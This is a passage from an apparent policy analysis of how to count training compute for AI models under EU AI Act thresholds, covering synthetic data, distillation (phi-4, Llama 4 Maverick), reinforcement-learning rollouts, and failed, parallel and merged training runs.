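The 25% is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, which generated the data. If GPT-4o wrote only the 580 billion tokens that Microsoft kept, 25% corresponds to a model with about 180 billion active parameters. But Microsoft also generated text it didn't keep. For questions collected from websites, Abdin and colleagues generated several answers each and took a majority vote. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if none agreed, because it was too hard or ambiguous. In other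 steps, a model criticised and revised its own drafts.

Phi-4 stays far below 10^25 FLOP, at 8.4 × 10^23 without generating the synthetic data and about 1.05 × 10^24 with it. Only counting GPT-4o's training compute could put it above 10^25. Casper and colleagues would normally exclude that compute because another company trained GPT-4o, but they treat formal partners as one developer, and Microsoft, which developed phi-4, is a longstanding partner of OpenAI.

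According to Epoch AI, models generated whole training environments for Moonshot's Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and the criteria for grading attempts. Kimi K2 then trained in these environments, so it learned largely from its own attempts rather than from text written by another model.

Writing an environment takes little compute. A 400-billion-parameter model would use 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP to write 100,000 environments of 20,000 tokens each, which is 0.02% of the compute used to pre-train the 100-billion-parameter model. Under the Commission's general rule, this compute would likely count because it contributes to capability, while Erben and colleagues would probably exclude it because the environments are reusable data. Counting it hardly changes the total, even though the environments may have a large effect on what the model learns.

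### Soft labels under the rules: Llama 4

The European Commission doesn't say whether a student model's training compute includes the compute used to run a teacher model to produce soft labels. Its general rule suggests that this compute should count, and Erben and colleagues do count it.

Counting the teacher's compute could put Llama 4 Maverick over the threshold. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Maverick and a second model, Scout, while their teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and Behemoth has 288 billion. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maverick was trained on 22 trillion tokens, which takes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using Behemoth to generate soft labels for all of those tokens would take 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.6 times as much.

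Meta used codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher while the teacher is still training. The predictions Behemoth made for its own training text could therefore also serve as Maverick's targets. Meta ran extra forward passes only for text that was in Maverick's training data but not in Behemoth's. The shared passes covered most of Maverick's data, so the extra passes covered less than half of the 22 trillion tokens and took less than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

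Epoch AI estimates Behemoth's own training at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table combines these figures, leaving out Maverick's post-training.

| What counts toward Maverick's total | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and the extra teacher passes | Less than 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Its own training and every teacher pass that supplied its labels | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
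| Its own training, the extra passes and the teacher's training | 5.4–6.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Codistillation trains the teacher and student together, so most of the passes that produce soft labels are part of the teacher's training, which the Commission exempts. A developer that trained the teacher first and ran it afterwards to produce the labels would have a weaker case for leaving those passes out of the student's training compute.

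The method also falls between two categories that Erben and colleagues use. They count only the passes that supply labels when the teacher is frozen, and the training of both models when two models improve each other. Behemoth was still learning when it taught Maverick, but Meta doesn't describe it as learning from Maverick in return.

Either of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals would bring Maverick under the law, because its teacher exceeds the threshold and its own training compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP, their lower limit for student models.

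A company could also keep a large teacher off the European market and sell only the student there. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, doubts that this strategy would work. Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, a model can also qualify as having high-impact capabilities on the basis of benchmarks and other technical tools. But the Commission would first have to notice the student, whose compute total would not draw attention to it.

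Outsiders can make these estimates for Llama 4 because Meta published its models' active parameter counts. Several leading developers no longer publish such figures, so similar estimates for many newer models would be guesses.

### Publishing a dataset to lower the total

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it can be hard to recognise. That is a good reason to exempt a developer that downloads a dataset of unknown origin, but the exemption also covers a developer that generated the data itself and so knows it is synthetic.

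In an earlier example, a 100-billion-parameter model was trained on the best trillion of ten trillion tokens generated by a 400-billion-parameter model, for a total of 1.52 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer posts the trillion tokens online, it can argue that the total is now 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model's weights are the same.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers the compute used to generate the nine trillion tokens that the developer rejected and did not publish. If those tokens were necessary to find the good ones, as the Commission reasons, that compute was part of generating the published data and should be exempt too. A cautious developer could publish the rejected samples as well.

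The annex on counting doesn't specify when a dataset has to become public, or what makes it publicly accessible. A developer could finish training, see that its compute total is too high, and then publish the dataset.

Publishing the data lets competitors train on it without paying to generate it. Generating the ten trillion tokens in this example would cost about $6 million at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used. A company whose advantage lies in its data is unlikely to give it away to avoid some evaluations and reports. The incentive to publish is strongest for a developer slightly above the threshold whose data has little commercial value. Publication would also benefit researchers, who could inspect the data, and smaller developers, who could use it.

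The Commission could keep those benefits and remove most of the incentive by exempting only data that the developer neither generated nor commissioned. That would be stricter than the six-month rule that Casper and colleagues suggest for open resources.

### Text bought from another company

A developer can also pay to use another company's closed model through an online interface. It knows how many tokens it bought, including the ones it rejected, but it usually doesn't know the model's parameter count, N, so it can't calculate the compute by multiplying the tokens by 2 × N. Erben and colleagues mention such models as a practical limit on what a count can include, since the developer has no access to the hardware.

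The Commission's rule on private synthetic data has no exception for purchased data, but the developer may estimate the compute if it documents its assumptions and the uncertainty.

Often the developer doesn't need to know the closed model's exact size. For example, training the 100-billion-parameter model takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a closed model might generate one trillion of the training tokens. Generation adds 10^23 FLOP if the closed model has 50 billion active parameters, and 2 × 10^24 if it has a trillion. Even in the larger case, the total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

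If the developer bought ten trillion tokens and kept the best trillion, the size matters. The developer has 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP left before it reaches the threshold, and

2.8 × 10^24 / (2 × 10^13) = 1.4 × 10^11

The total therefore exceeds the threshold if the closed model has more than 140 billion active parameters. Finding out whether it does is easier than finding out the exact number, because the supplier might be willing to confirm that its model is above or below a given size even if it considers the exact size a trade secret.

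The supplier's bill gives a rough upper limit on the compute used. At the 2024 rental prices, $500,000 pays for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a supplier that makes a profit spends less on computing than it charges. The limit for a given bill has to rise as chips get cheaper, and it doesn't hold if the supplier sells at a loss.

If neither method settles the question, the developer has to choose between risking an overestimate, which brings extra duties, and an underestimate, which can bring a fine. A developer that buys a finished dataset may not know which model generated the text, so it would need to ask for the seller's compute figures in the purchase contract.

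### How much a student learns from its teacher

A teacher's compute matters for regulation only if the student acquires the teacher's abilities. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, according to Epoch AI. It had 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Later students were smaller relative to their teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos cite TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and MiniMA, which learned from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using a fiftieth of the compute. These ratios don't measure how much the students learned.

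Fine-tuning on synthetic text can teach a model a particular skill with very little compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on good synthetic data, which took about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Erben and colleagues add that small models still seem less flexible than larger ones when reasoning across different subjects.

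The phi-4 results show the same unevenness in more detail. The table compares phi-4 with GPT-4o and phi-3, an earlier Microsoft model of the same size and nearly the same architecture.

| Test | phi-3 | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
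| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 outscored its teacher model in science and mathematics but recalled far fewer facts. Microsoft also trained phi-4 to avoid making things up, which may have lowered its SimpleQA score. However, Abdin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic text. That model scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on a coding test but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

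Leaked test questions probably don't explain phi-4's mathematics scores. Abdin and colleagues also tested the model on American school mathematics competitions from November 2024, held after they had collected its training data, and it still outscored much larger models.

Some of phi-4's gains, however, came from human writing and filtering rather than from GPT-4o. Questions written by people were substantially more effective as training material than synthetic ones, and small errors in the human source text could badly degrade the synthetic text made from it. Voting and automatic tests also removed many of GPT-4o's mistakes. Adding GPT-4o's entire training compute to phi-4's total would therefore overstate GPT-4o's contribution.

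### Should a student inherit its teacher's compute?

Epoch AI raises but does not settle whether a small model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that wrote its data. If a threshold is meant to identify capable models, leaving out the teacher's compute can hide the main source of the student's ability. Maverick's own training, for example, took about 4% as much compute as that of its teacher, Behemoth. But counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student treats the two models as equals, and the phi-4 results show that a student can be far from equal to its teacher.

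Regulators could instead add to a student's own compute only the amount that the teacher saved it. Pistillo and Villalobos call the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch "adjusted compute". Based on their figures, distillation appears to reduce the compute needed by a factor of between 2.5 and 10. If the factor for Maverick was 2.5, its adjusted compute is 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the added amount is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6% of Behemoth's training compute. If the factor was 10, its adjusted compute is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the added amount is about 39% of Behemoth's. Maverick would cross the European threshold at any factor above about 4.5.

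Both factors come from other models, so they can't settle Maverick's case. But even the more generous factor supports counting less than half of the teacher's compute toward the student's total. An adjusted total would also vary by ability, because a teacher may save a student a lot of training in mathematics but very little in factual knowledge.

A regulator could avoid this estimate by using the teacher only to decide which students to examine, an approach close to that of New York's June 2025 bill. It could also make the extra duties depend on tests of the student itself. A strong student would then face those duties even if its own training used little compute, and a weak one would need only a short review.

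## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from its own attempts at a task rather than from another model's output. Producing and scoring those attempts can take more computation than updating the weights. A model's reported training compute therefore depends on whether the developer includes the computation used for the attempts.

### One training step

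In each step of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at every task in a batch. A checking program or reward model scores the rollouts, and the developer drops some and updates the weights with the rest. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds of this process.

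Developers discard some attempts because the model can't learn from them. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If eight attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, each score equals the average, so the comparison doesn't show how the model should change. Developers often can't tell which problems are useful until the model has tried them.

Suppose the model has N parameters, the reward model has N_R, and the developer uses a fraction f of the generated tokens to update the weights. For each generated token, the step takes

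- 2 × N FLOP to generate it,
- 2 × N_R FLOP to score it,
- 6 × f × N FLOP to update the weights.

The update includes a second forward pass because the backward pass needs intermediate results that the developer doesn't keep during generation.

Dividing by the parameter count N gives compute in FLOP per parameter per generated token. If the developer trains on a quarter of the rollouts, updating the weights takes 1.5 and generation adds 2, for a total of 3.5. If it trains on a tenth, updating takes 0.6 and the total is 2.6. Stricter selection reduces the compute used for updating but not for generation.

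The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If it generates 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, one of these units is 10^24 FLOP. The table adds the reinforcement learning compute to the pre-training compute.

| What counts besides pre-training | Units, a quarter used | Model's total | Units, a tenth used | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 1.5 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
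| Updates and generating the used rollouts | 2.0 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 0.8 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Updates and generating all rollouts | 3.5 | 1.07 × 10^25 | 2.6 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus scoring by a reward model of equal size | 5.5 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 4.6 | 1.18 × 10^25 |

The same training run can therefore fall on either side of the European threshold of 10^25.

### Whether the rules include rollouts

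The European Commission doesn't mention rollouts, but they seem to count under its general rule. Rollouts also resemble private synthetic data, for which discarded samples count, so a developer should probably count discarded rollouts too.

Erben and colleagues also appear to include rollouts, which depend on the model's current state, but their position on rollouts that the developer discards is less clear. The annex to their study lets developers exclude computation whose outputs are never used to calculate a weight update. A developer that uses only a tenth of its attempts could therefore exclude most of the computation used to generate them.

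This exclusion makes more sense for some dropped rollouts than for others. If the developer trains on the best two of eight attempts, the other six may still affect the update because their scores help set the average. If it drops all eight because they are all correct, none of them affects the update, but the model still had to generate them for the developer to find out that they were useless. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited insight into reinforcement learning for reasoning and would need more technical detail to give definitive guidance.

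The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the Commission doesn't define "directly". Read literally, the phrase includes the 6 FLOP per parameter per token used for updating and excludes generation. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase in their rule but interpret it to include generating training material that depends on the model's current state.

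The difference could matter for a small model, such as the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter example, which took 9 × 10^22 FLOP to pre-train. If it then generates 4 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on a quarter of them, the updates bring the total to 9.9 × 10^22, just below the threshold. Counting generation as well brings it to 1.11 × 10^23, above it. Its developer would have to choose an interpretation, whereas a developer near 10^25 can rely on the broader general rule.

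### Reward models, judges and checking programs

A developer has to train a reward model before using it, typically on answers that people or other models have ranked. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers point out that this can take a lot of compute, because a developer may generate millions of answers. They also report that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

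The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train reward models, but does not expressly exempt the compute used to run them. The exemption applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", which makes the rule unclear when a model acts as its own judge. Training the model to judge changes its own weights, and the Commission says that compute directly contributing to weight updates always counts. A developer could cite the exemption to leave that training out, but the more natural reading is that it counts because the updated weights become part of the released model.

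Erben and colleagues count only the forward passes of a frozen reward model, as they do for a frozen teacher. But a reward model that the developer keeps retraining on the main model's latest answers is more like one of two models that train each other, so their approach could count training compute that the Commission exempts.

Scoring can also take more compute than generation and updating combined. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model judges the 10 trillion tokens from the earlier example. Reading them all takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the 100-billion-parameter model's pre-training took. If a quarter of the rollouts are useful, this brings the smaller model's total to 1.87 × 10^25 FLOP. Scoring would take even more compute if the judge wrote out its reasoning first. If the judge reads only the final answers, and these make up a twentieth of the text, scoring takes 4 × 10^23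 FLOP.

Scoring takes very little arithmetic when a program can check the result. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with the correct one. For code, it runs a set of tests, usually on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. A ten-second test on a processor core that performs at most 10^11 operations a second takes no more than 10^12 operations. The 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 10,000-token attempt, about 2,000 times as much.

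The Commission's formula for estimating compute from hardware covers "GPUs or other hardware units", so the type of processor used to run code doesn't exempt that computation. But running code consists largely of integer operations, which the AI Act doesn't count. California's law counts them, though at this scale they would hardly change the total.

The compute used by simulated environments varies more. A simulated website or file system adds little, much like the coding tests. A physics simulator does a lot of floating-point arithmetic, often on the same kind of chip that trains the model. In other environments, a second language model plays a customer or a colleague. If that model also has 100 billion parameters and writes as much text as the model in training, it adds another 2 units to the table above. The Commission's general rule suggests counting the simulator and the second model,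 since the training depends on both, but its guidelines address neither.

### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 405B

Erben and colleagues use two cases to show how much the treatment of generated material can matter. One is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which a neural network suggested moves for each board position. A search procedure then explored how the game might continue and produced better suggestions, and the network trained to match them.

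The search took about 540 times as much compute per move as the training. If training on a position takes three times as much compute as a forward pass, the search used about as much compute as 1,600 forward passes per move. Most of the moves it explored were never played, but Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to explore them.

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so the European rules for general-purpose models would not have applied to it. But researchers have begun to use self-play with language models. A language model trained in the same proportions, with 2 × 10^22 FLOP of weight updates, would total 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP including the search. Without the search, its total would be below even the lower European threshold.

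The preference tuning of Tülu 405B, AllenAI's open model, is at the other extreme. AllenAI collected answers from a pool of other models and from Tülu itself, and had a capable model such as GPT-4o grade them. It then formed pairs of better and worse answers. Tülu trained on about 150 million tokens of these pairs, using 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A frozen copy of the model also processed them, at 2 FLOP, to provide a baseline for measuring how far the trained model had moved. The two together took

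8 × 1.5 × 10^8 × 4.05 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

against about 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training.

Erben and colleagues count the compute for the frozen copy's pass because its output is of no use for training other models. They leave out the compute for generating the answers and grades, which other developers could reuse. Yet some of the answers came from Tülu, so they depended on its state much as rollouts do. The inconsistency has almost no effect in this case, because even if Tülu had written ten tokens for every one it trained on, generating them would have taken 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% of the original training compute.

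Rollout accounting would have made little difference to most language models while post-training remained that small.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

OpenAI increased pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers have since shifted towards applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-trained models.

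DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 20% of its compute in post-training, an early sign that post-training's share was growing. Erben and colleagues say they probably wouldn't have expected such a large share a year earlier.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts with a tenth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up in about half a year. Such growth can't continue for long, because once reinforcement learning uses most of a company's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the company adds chips.

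By January 2026, the leading companies were focusing on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis. Lambert made a similar observation in November. He thinks few groups can now afford the full post-training that frontier models receive, much as few could afford pre-training at the start of 2023.

Cursor has disclosed the clearest case of reinforcement learning using more compute than the base model's pre-training. Its coding model Composer 1.5 did so, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor had increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, so the earlier amount was already more than 5% of the pre-training compute. Handy AI's figure of 85% for the successor, Composer 2.5, covers all of Cursor's own training, which may include more than reinforcement learning. Cursor's proportions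 may not apply to general assistants, because it specialises in programming, where software can check many results automatically.

Major AI companies generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

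This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show how much of the compute went to reinforcement learning. Without that breakdown, even an exact total is hard to convert to another counting rule. Suppose a model has a reported total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, half of it for reinforcement learning, where the developer counted only weight updates on a quarter of the rollouts. Counting the generation of all the rollouts would add 6 × 10^25 and bring the total to 1.5 × 10^26, above California's threshold. If the reported figure already included generation, the total would stay at 9 × 10^25. McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

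Anthropic also published its models' pre-training loss that day. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores suggest that later training mattered a good deal, but they don't show how much compute it took.

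Reinforcement learning's share of compute can also depend on whether a company measures chip time or operations. A developer that says reinforcement learning used half its compute might mean either one. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, a company that splits its chip time equally between the two performs a third of its operations in reinforcement learning.

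### Updates after release

A developer can keep improving a model after release with more reinforcement learning, so its total training compute may cross a threshold months later. Erben and colleagues expect that developers may move from separate training runs to continuous updating, and they note that OpenAI's frequent updates already make new models hard to distinguish from modified versions of existing ones. The LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov infers from published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably also continuing to pre-train existing models.

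The Commission's lifecycle rule treats all the developer's later work on a model as part of that model, so giving an update a new name doesn't restart the compute count. Starting a new training run from the old weights doesn't restart it either, because the compute used to produce those weights also counts. Only a new pre-training run from random weights clearly resets the count to zero.

The rule determines which computation to add, but it can still be uncertain when the total reaches 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, then adds 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning a month, including the generation of rollouts. The model reaches the threshold after eight months. If the developer trains on a quarter of the rollouts and counts only the updates, each month adds 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model reaches the threshold after almost nineteen months.

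Uncertainty in the starting figure has an even larger effect. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the model in this example might have started anywhere between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It could have been over the threshold on release, or it could take three years to reach it. The extra duties begin when the model crosses the threshold, so the developer might not know whether it should already be reporting serious incidents.

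The duty to notify begins earlier, once the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. For an ordinary training run, Erben and colleagues recommend notification when the developer has settled the design and committed the chips, usually no more than two weeks before training starts. Because continuous updating has no such moment, they suggest that the developer instead notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

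They don't propose a length for that period, and the length would determine when the developer must notify the Commission here. If the developer plans its monthly updates from the start, a one-year period would require notification at release, because the model crosses the threshold after eight months. A six-month period would let the developer wait until the third month. A longer period gives the Commission more warning but relies on plans that the developer may change.

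Continual training raises another counting problem when a developer trains on answers the model has already given to customers. Serving customers doesn't normally count as training, but these answers come from the current model and help improve it, much like rollouts. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data because the developer had to generate it to find the good samples. Answering customers would have taken the same computation even if the developer had never trained on the answers, which is a good reason to count the scoring and weight updates but not the original generation. The guidelines don't address this case. However, a developer that generated extra answers to the same requests solely for training would have little basis for excluding them.

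## Failed, parallel and merged training runs

Many training runs never lead to a released model. Developers test settings on small models, abandon full-size runs, return to an earlier checkpoint after a fault, and train several versions to keep one. These cases differ in how much computation they use and in whether any of it contributes to the released weights, though people tend to call them all failed training.

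Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run so that they can resume after a crash. Checkpoints also make it possible to trace the released weights back through earlier versions to the random initial weights. Only training along that path shaped the released weights, however much the engineers learned from side branches.

### Four kinds of failed run

The table adds four kinds of extra work to the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, whose successful training run on 12 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The released weights don't include the results of any of this extra work.

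| Extra work | Extra FLOP | Update-only count | Whole-development count | EU guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty small trials to choose settings | 3 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 if people drew the lessons |
| A full run abandoned after 9 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| One trillion tokens of training undone by returning to a checkpoint | 6 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | Probably 7.2 × 10^24 |
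| Three more full runs in parallel, not released | 2.16 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 2.88 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 if people chose the winner |

The EU total excludes the abandoned run only if the developer carries nothing but knowledge into the next run. If the developer starts the new run from the abandoned weights, the 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train them count toward the total and put the model over the EU threshold. If the developer instead uses the abandoned model as a teacher, it can leave out the compute used to train that model.

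For the run that returns to a checkpoint, the European Commission's wording supports both counting and excluding the discarded training. Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model always counts, and training on the discarded trillion tokens did update the model's parameters. But that training added nothing to what the released model can do, so the general rule favours leaving it out. An estimate based on chip time will include this compute unless the developer subtracts it.

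Parallel runs raise the whole-development count the most, although choosing among them may improve the model very little. Suppose the four runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation in loss of about 1%, roughly the spread that Pistillo and Villalobos took from the Chinchilla data. The best of the four would then beat the average by about 1%. Under the same scaling law, a single run could gain as much with 7% more compute, whereas counting all four runs adds 300% to the total. If the runs test different recipes, the best may be much better than the rest, which would strengthen Casper and colleagues' argument for counting every version.

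### How much computation goes into experiments

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a full tally of the chip time used in pre-training SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The main run took 276,480 chip-hours, or 63% of the total. More than 100 trials took another 115,200, and debugging and a restart took 46,080.

The team restarted the run after a trillion tokens, when a problem appeared that the small trials had not revealed. It had used 384 chips for three days before the restart, about a tenth of the chip time that the main run later took.

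By the 6 × N × D rule, SmolLM3's main run took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A standard trial trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, so the main run used as much compute as more than 700 such trials. Each chip performed about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second while a trial was running, and averaged about 2.0 × 10^14 over the main run, including downtime. These rates are close enough to make chip-hours a fair guide to operations here, and a whole-development count of SmolLM3's pre-training would come to roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

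Commercial developers seem to spend a larger share of their compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute (about $5 billion), 12.3% of Z.ai's (about $216 million) and 22.6% of MiniMax's (about $141 million). A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's share fits that pattern but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

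The OpenAI figure is based on press reports of the company's accounts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on what it called training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. If it had assumed three, the final runs' share would be 8%. Even OpenAI's training category was about six times the estimated cost of its final runs, so "training compute" in a company's accounts can cover much more than the run that produced a model.

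The remaining 90% includes synthetic data and unreleased models that may have contributed to released ones, so not all of it is failed training. This share would also be smaller if measured in operations instead of dollars. If the other work got half as many operations per dollar as the final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of operations, and a count covering all development would average nearly six times the final runs' operations instead of ten times.

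OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI still cites the 2024 estimate of the split between experiments and final runs in its more recent work on who uses AI chips.

### When software picks the winner

The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This clearly covers the compute for fifty trials if an engineer reads the results and then sets the learning rate. But the final model can also benefit from trials without any human learning from them. A program can launch the trials, compare their losses and pass the best settings to the full run, and an AI agent can also propose the experiments, write the code and decide what to try next.

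Taken literally, the exclusion then doesn't apply, and the trials count under the general rule because they contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's reason for counting discarded synthetic samples supports this reading, because finding the best of fifty runs likewise requires carrying out all fifty.

Suppose an agent runs 500 trials of 6 × 10^21 FLOP each before the 100-billion-parameter model's main run. The trials add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the EU total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The agent's own work adds very little, since a 400-billion-parameter model uses only 8 × 10^21 FLOP to process 10 billion tokens. If engineers had run the same trials and picked the same settings, the model would be identical, but the EU total would be 7.2 × 10^24. In both cases, the update-only count excludes the trials and the whole-development count includes them, so only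 the EU total depends on whether an agent or engineers chose the settings.

That result is strange, and there is a reasonable argument against it. The search produces only a short list of settings, which another company might have found in a published paper. The April 2025 draft excluded the search for good settings before pre-training, regardless of who carried it out. The final text lacks that provision, so a developer can't rely on it.

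*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre that calls for hard limits on training compute, proposes a similar rule. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed a model's output, going back to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. Trials that developers discard "on the basis of human judgment" don't count, which implies that trials discarded by a program do.

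Human judgement can be hard to establish. In the example, an engineer who approves the agent's choice without examining it could claim to have learned a lesson, and so remove 3 × 10^24 FLOP from the total. Aguirre's requirement of a significant change would rule that out, but the Commission doesn't specify how much a person must contribute. That omission will matter more if AI systems take over more of the research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect.

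### Averaging and merging weights

A developer can merge the models from parallel runs instead of choosing one, for example by averaging their corresponding weights. Averaging ten models of 100 billion parameters takes about 10^12 operations, which is negligible. The main question is how much of the earlier training to count, since all of it contributed to the released weights.

For merged models, the Commission counts the compute used to train the weights that were combined. It doesn't explain how to count training that those models share.

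When a developer averages checkpoints from one run, which often makes the result more reliable on new data, the compute used to reach them overlaps almost completely. Suppose the developer averages the 100-billion-parameter model's weights after 10, 11 and 12 trillion tokens. Reaching those checkpoints took 6.0, 6.6 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. These add up to 1.98 × 10^25, almost twice the European threshold, but most of that sum is the same training counted three times. Erben and colleagues would add only the new compute between checkpoints, which gives 7.2 × 10^24. The Commission's text is compatible with this, since the developer performed each operation once.

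Merging models that specialise in different things adds more compute to the total. If the developer makes three copies of the finished model and trains each for another 10^24 FLOP, one on code, one on mathematics and one on languages, each copy has a total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the three specialisations, which puts the merged model at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, although each copy was below it.

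Erben and colleagues accept this result even though they expect merging to add less capability than the extra compute suggests. Their worry that thresholds deter useful research also applies here, since some developers routinely merge parallel branches. The rule also ignores how much each model contributes to the merge. If a developer mixed 99% of one model's weights with 1% of another's, all of the second model's separate training would still count.

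### Ten models in one

A developer can also use trained models as parts of a larger one. Sparse models use a technique called mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. The developer can take the experts from existing models instead of training them from random weights, then add a router and train the combined model for a while longer.

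Erben and colleagues suggest that when ten models of 10^25 FLOP each are combined in this way, the result should count as 10^25 FLOP, the largest single total, rather than 10^26. In their view, the combined model mainly draws on abilities its parts already have. Under the Commission's rule on reused weights, the ten totals add up to 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum, which usually favours a low count, also includes all the computation when a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further.

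The answer also depends on how the ten models came about and on what the developer does with them:

| Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each | Adding everything | Study's rule for merged models | Study's rule for building blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Shared base of 9 × 10^24, then 10^24 each | 10^26, or 1.9 × 10^25 if the base counts once | 1.9 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

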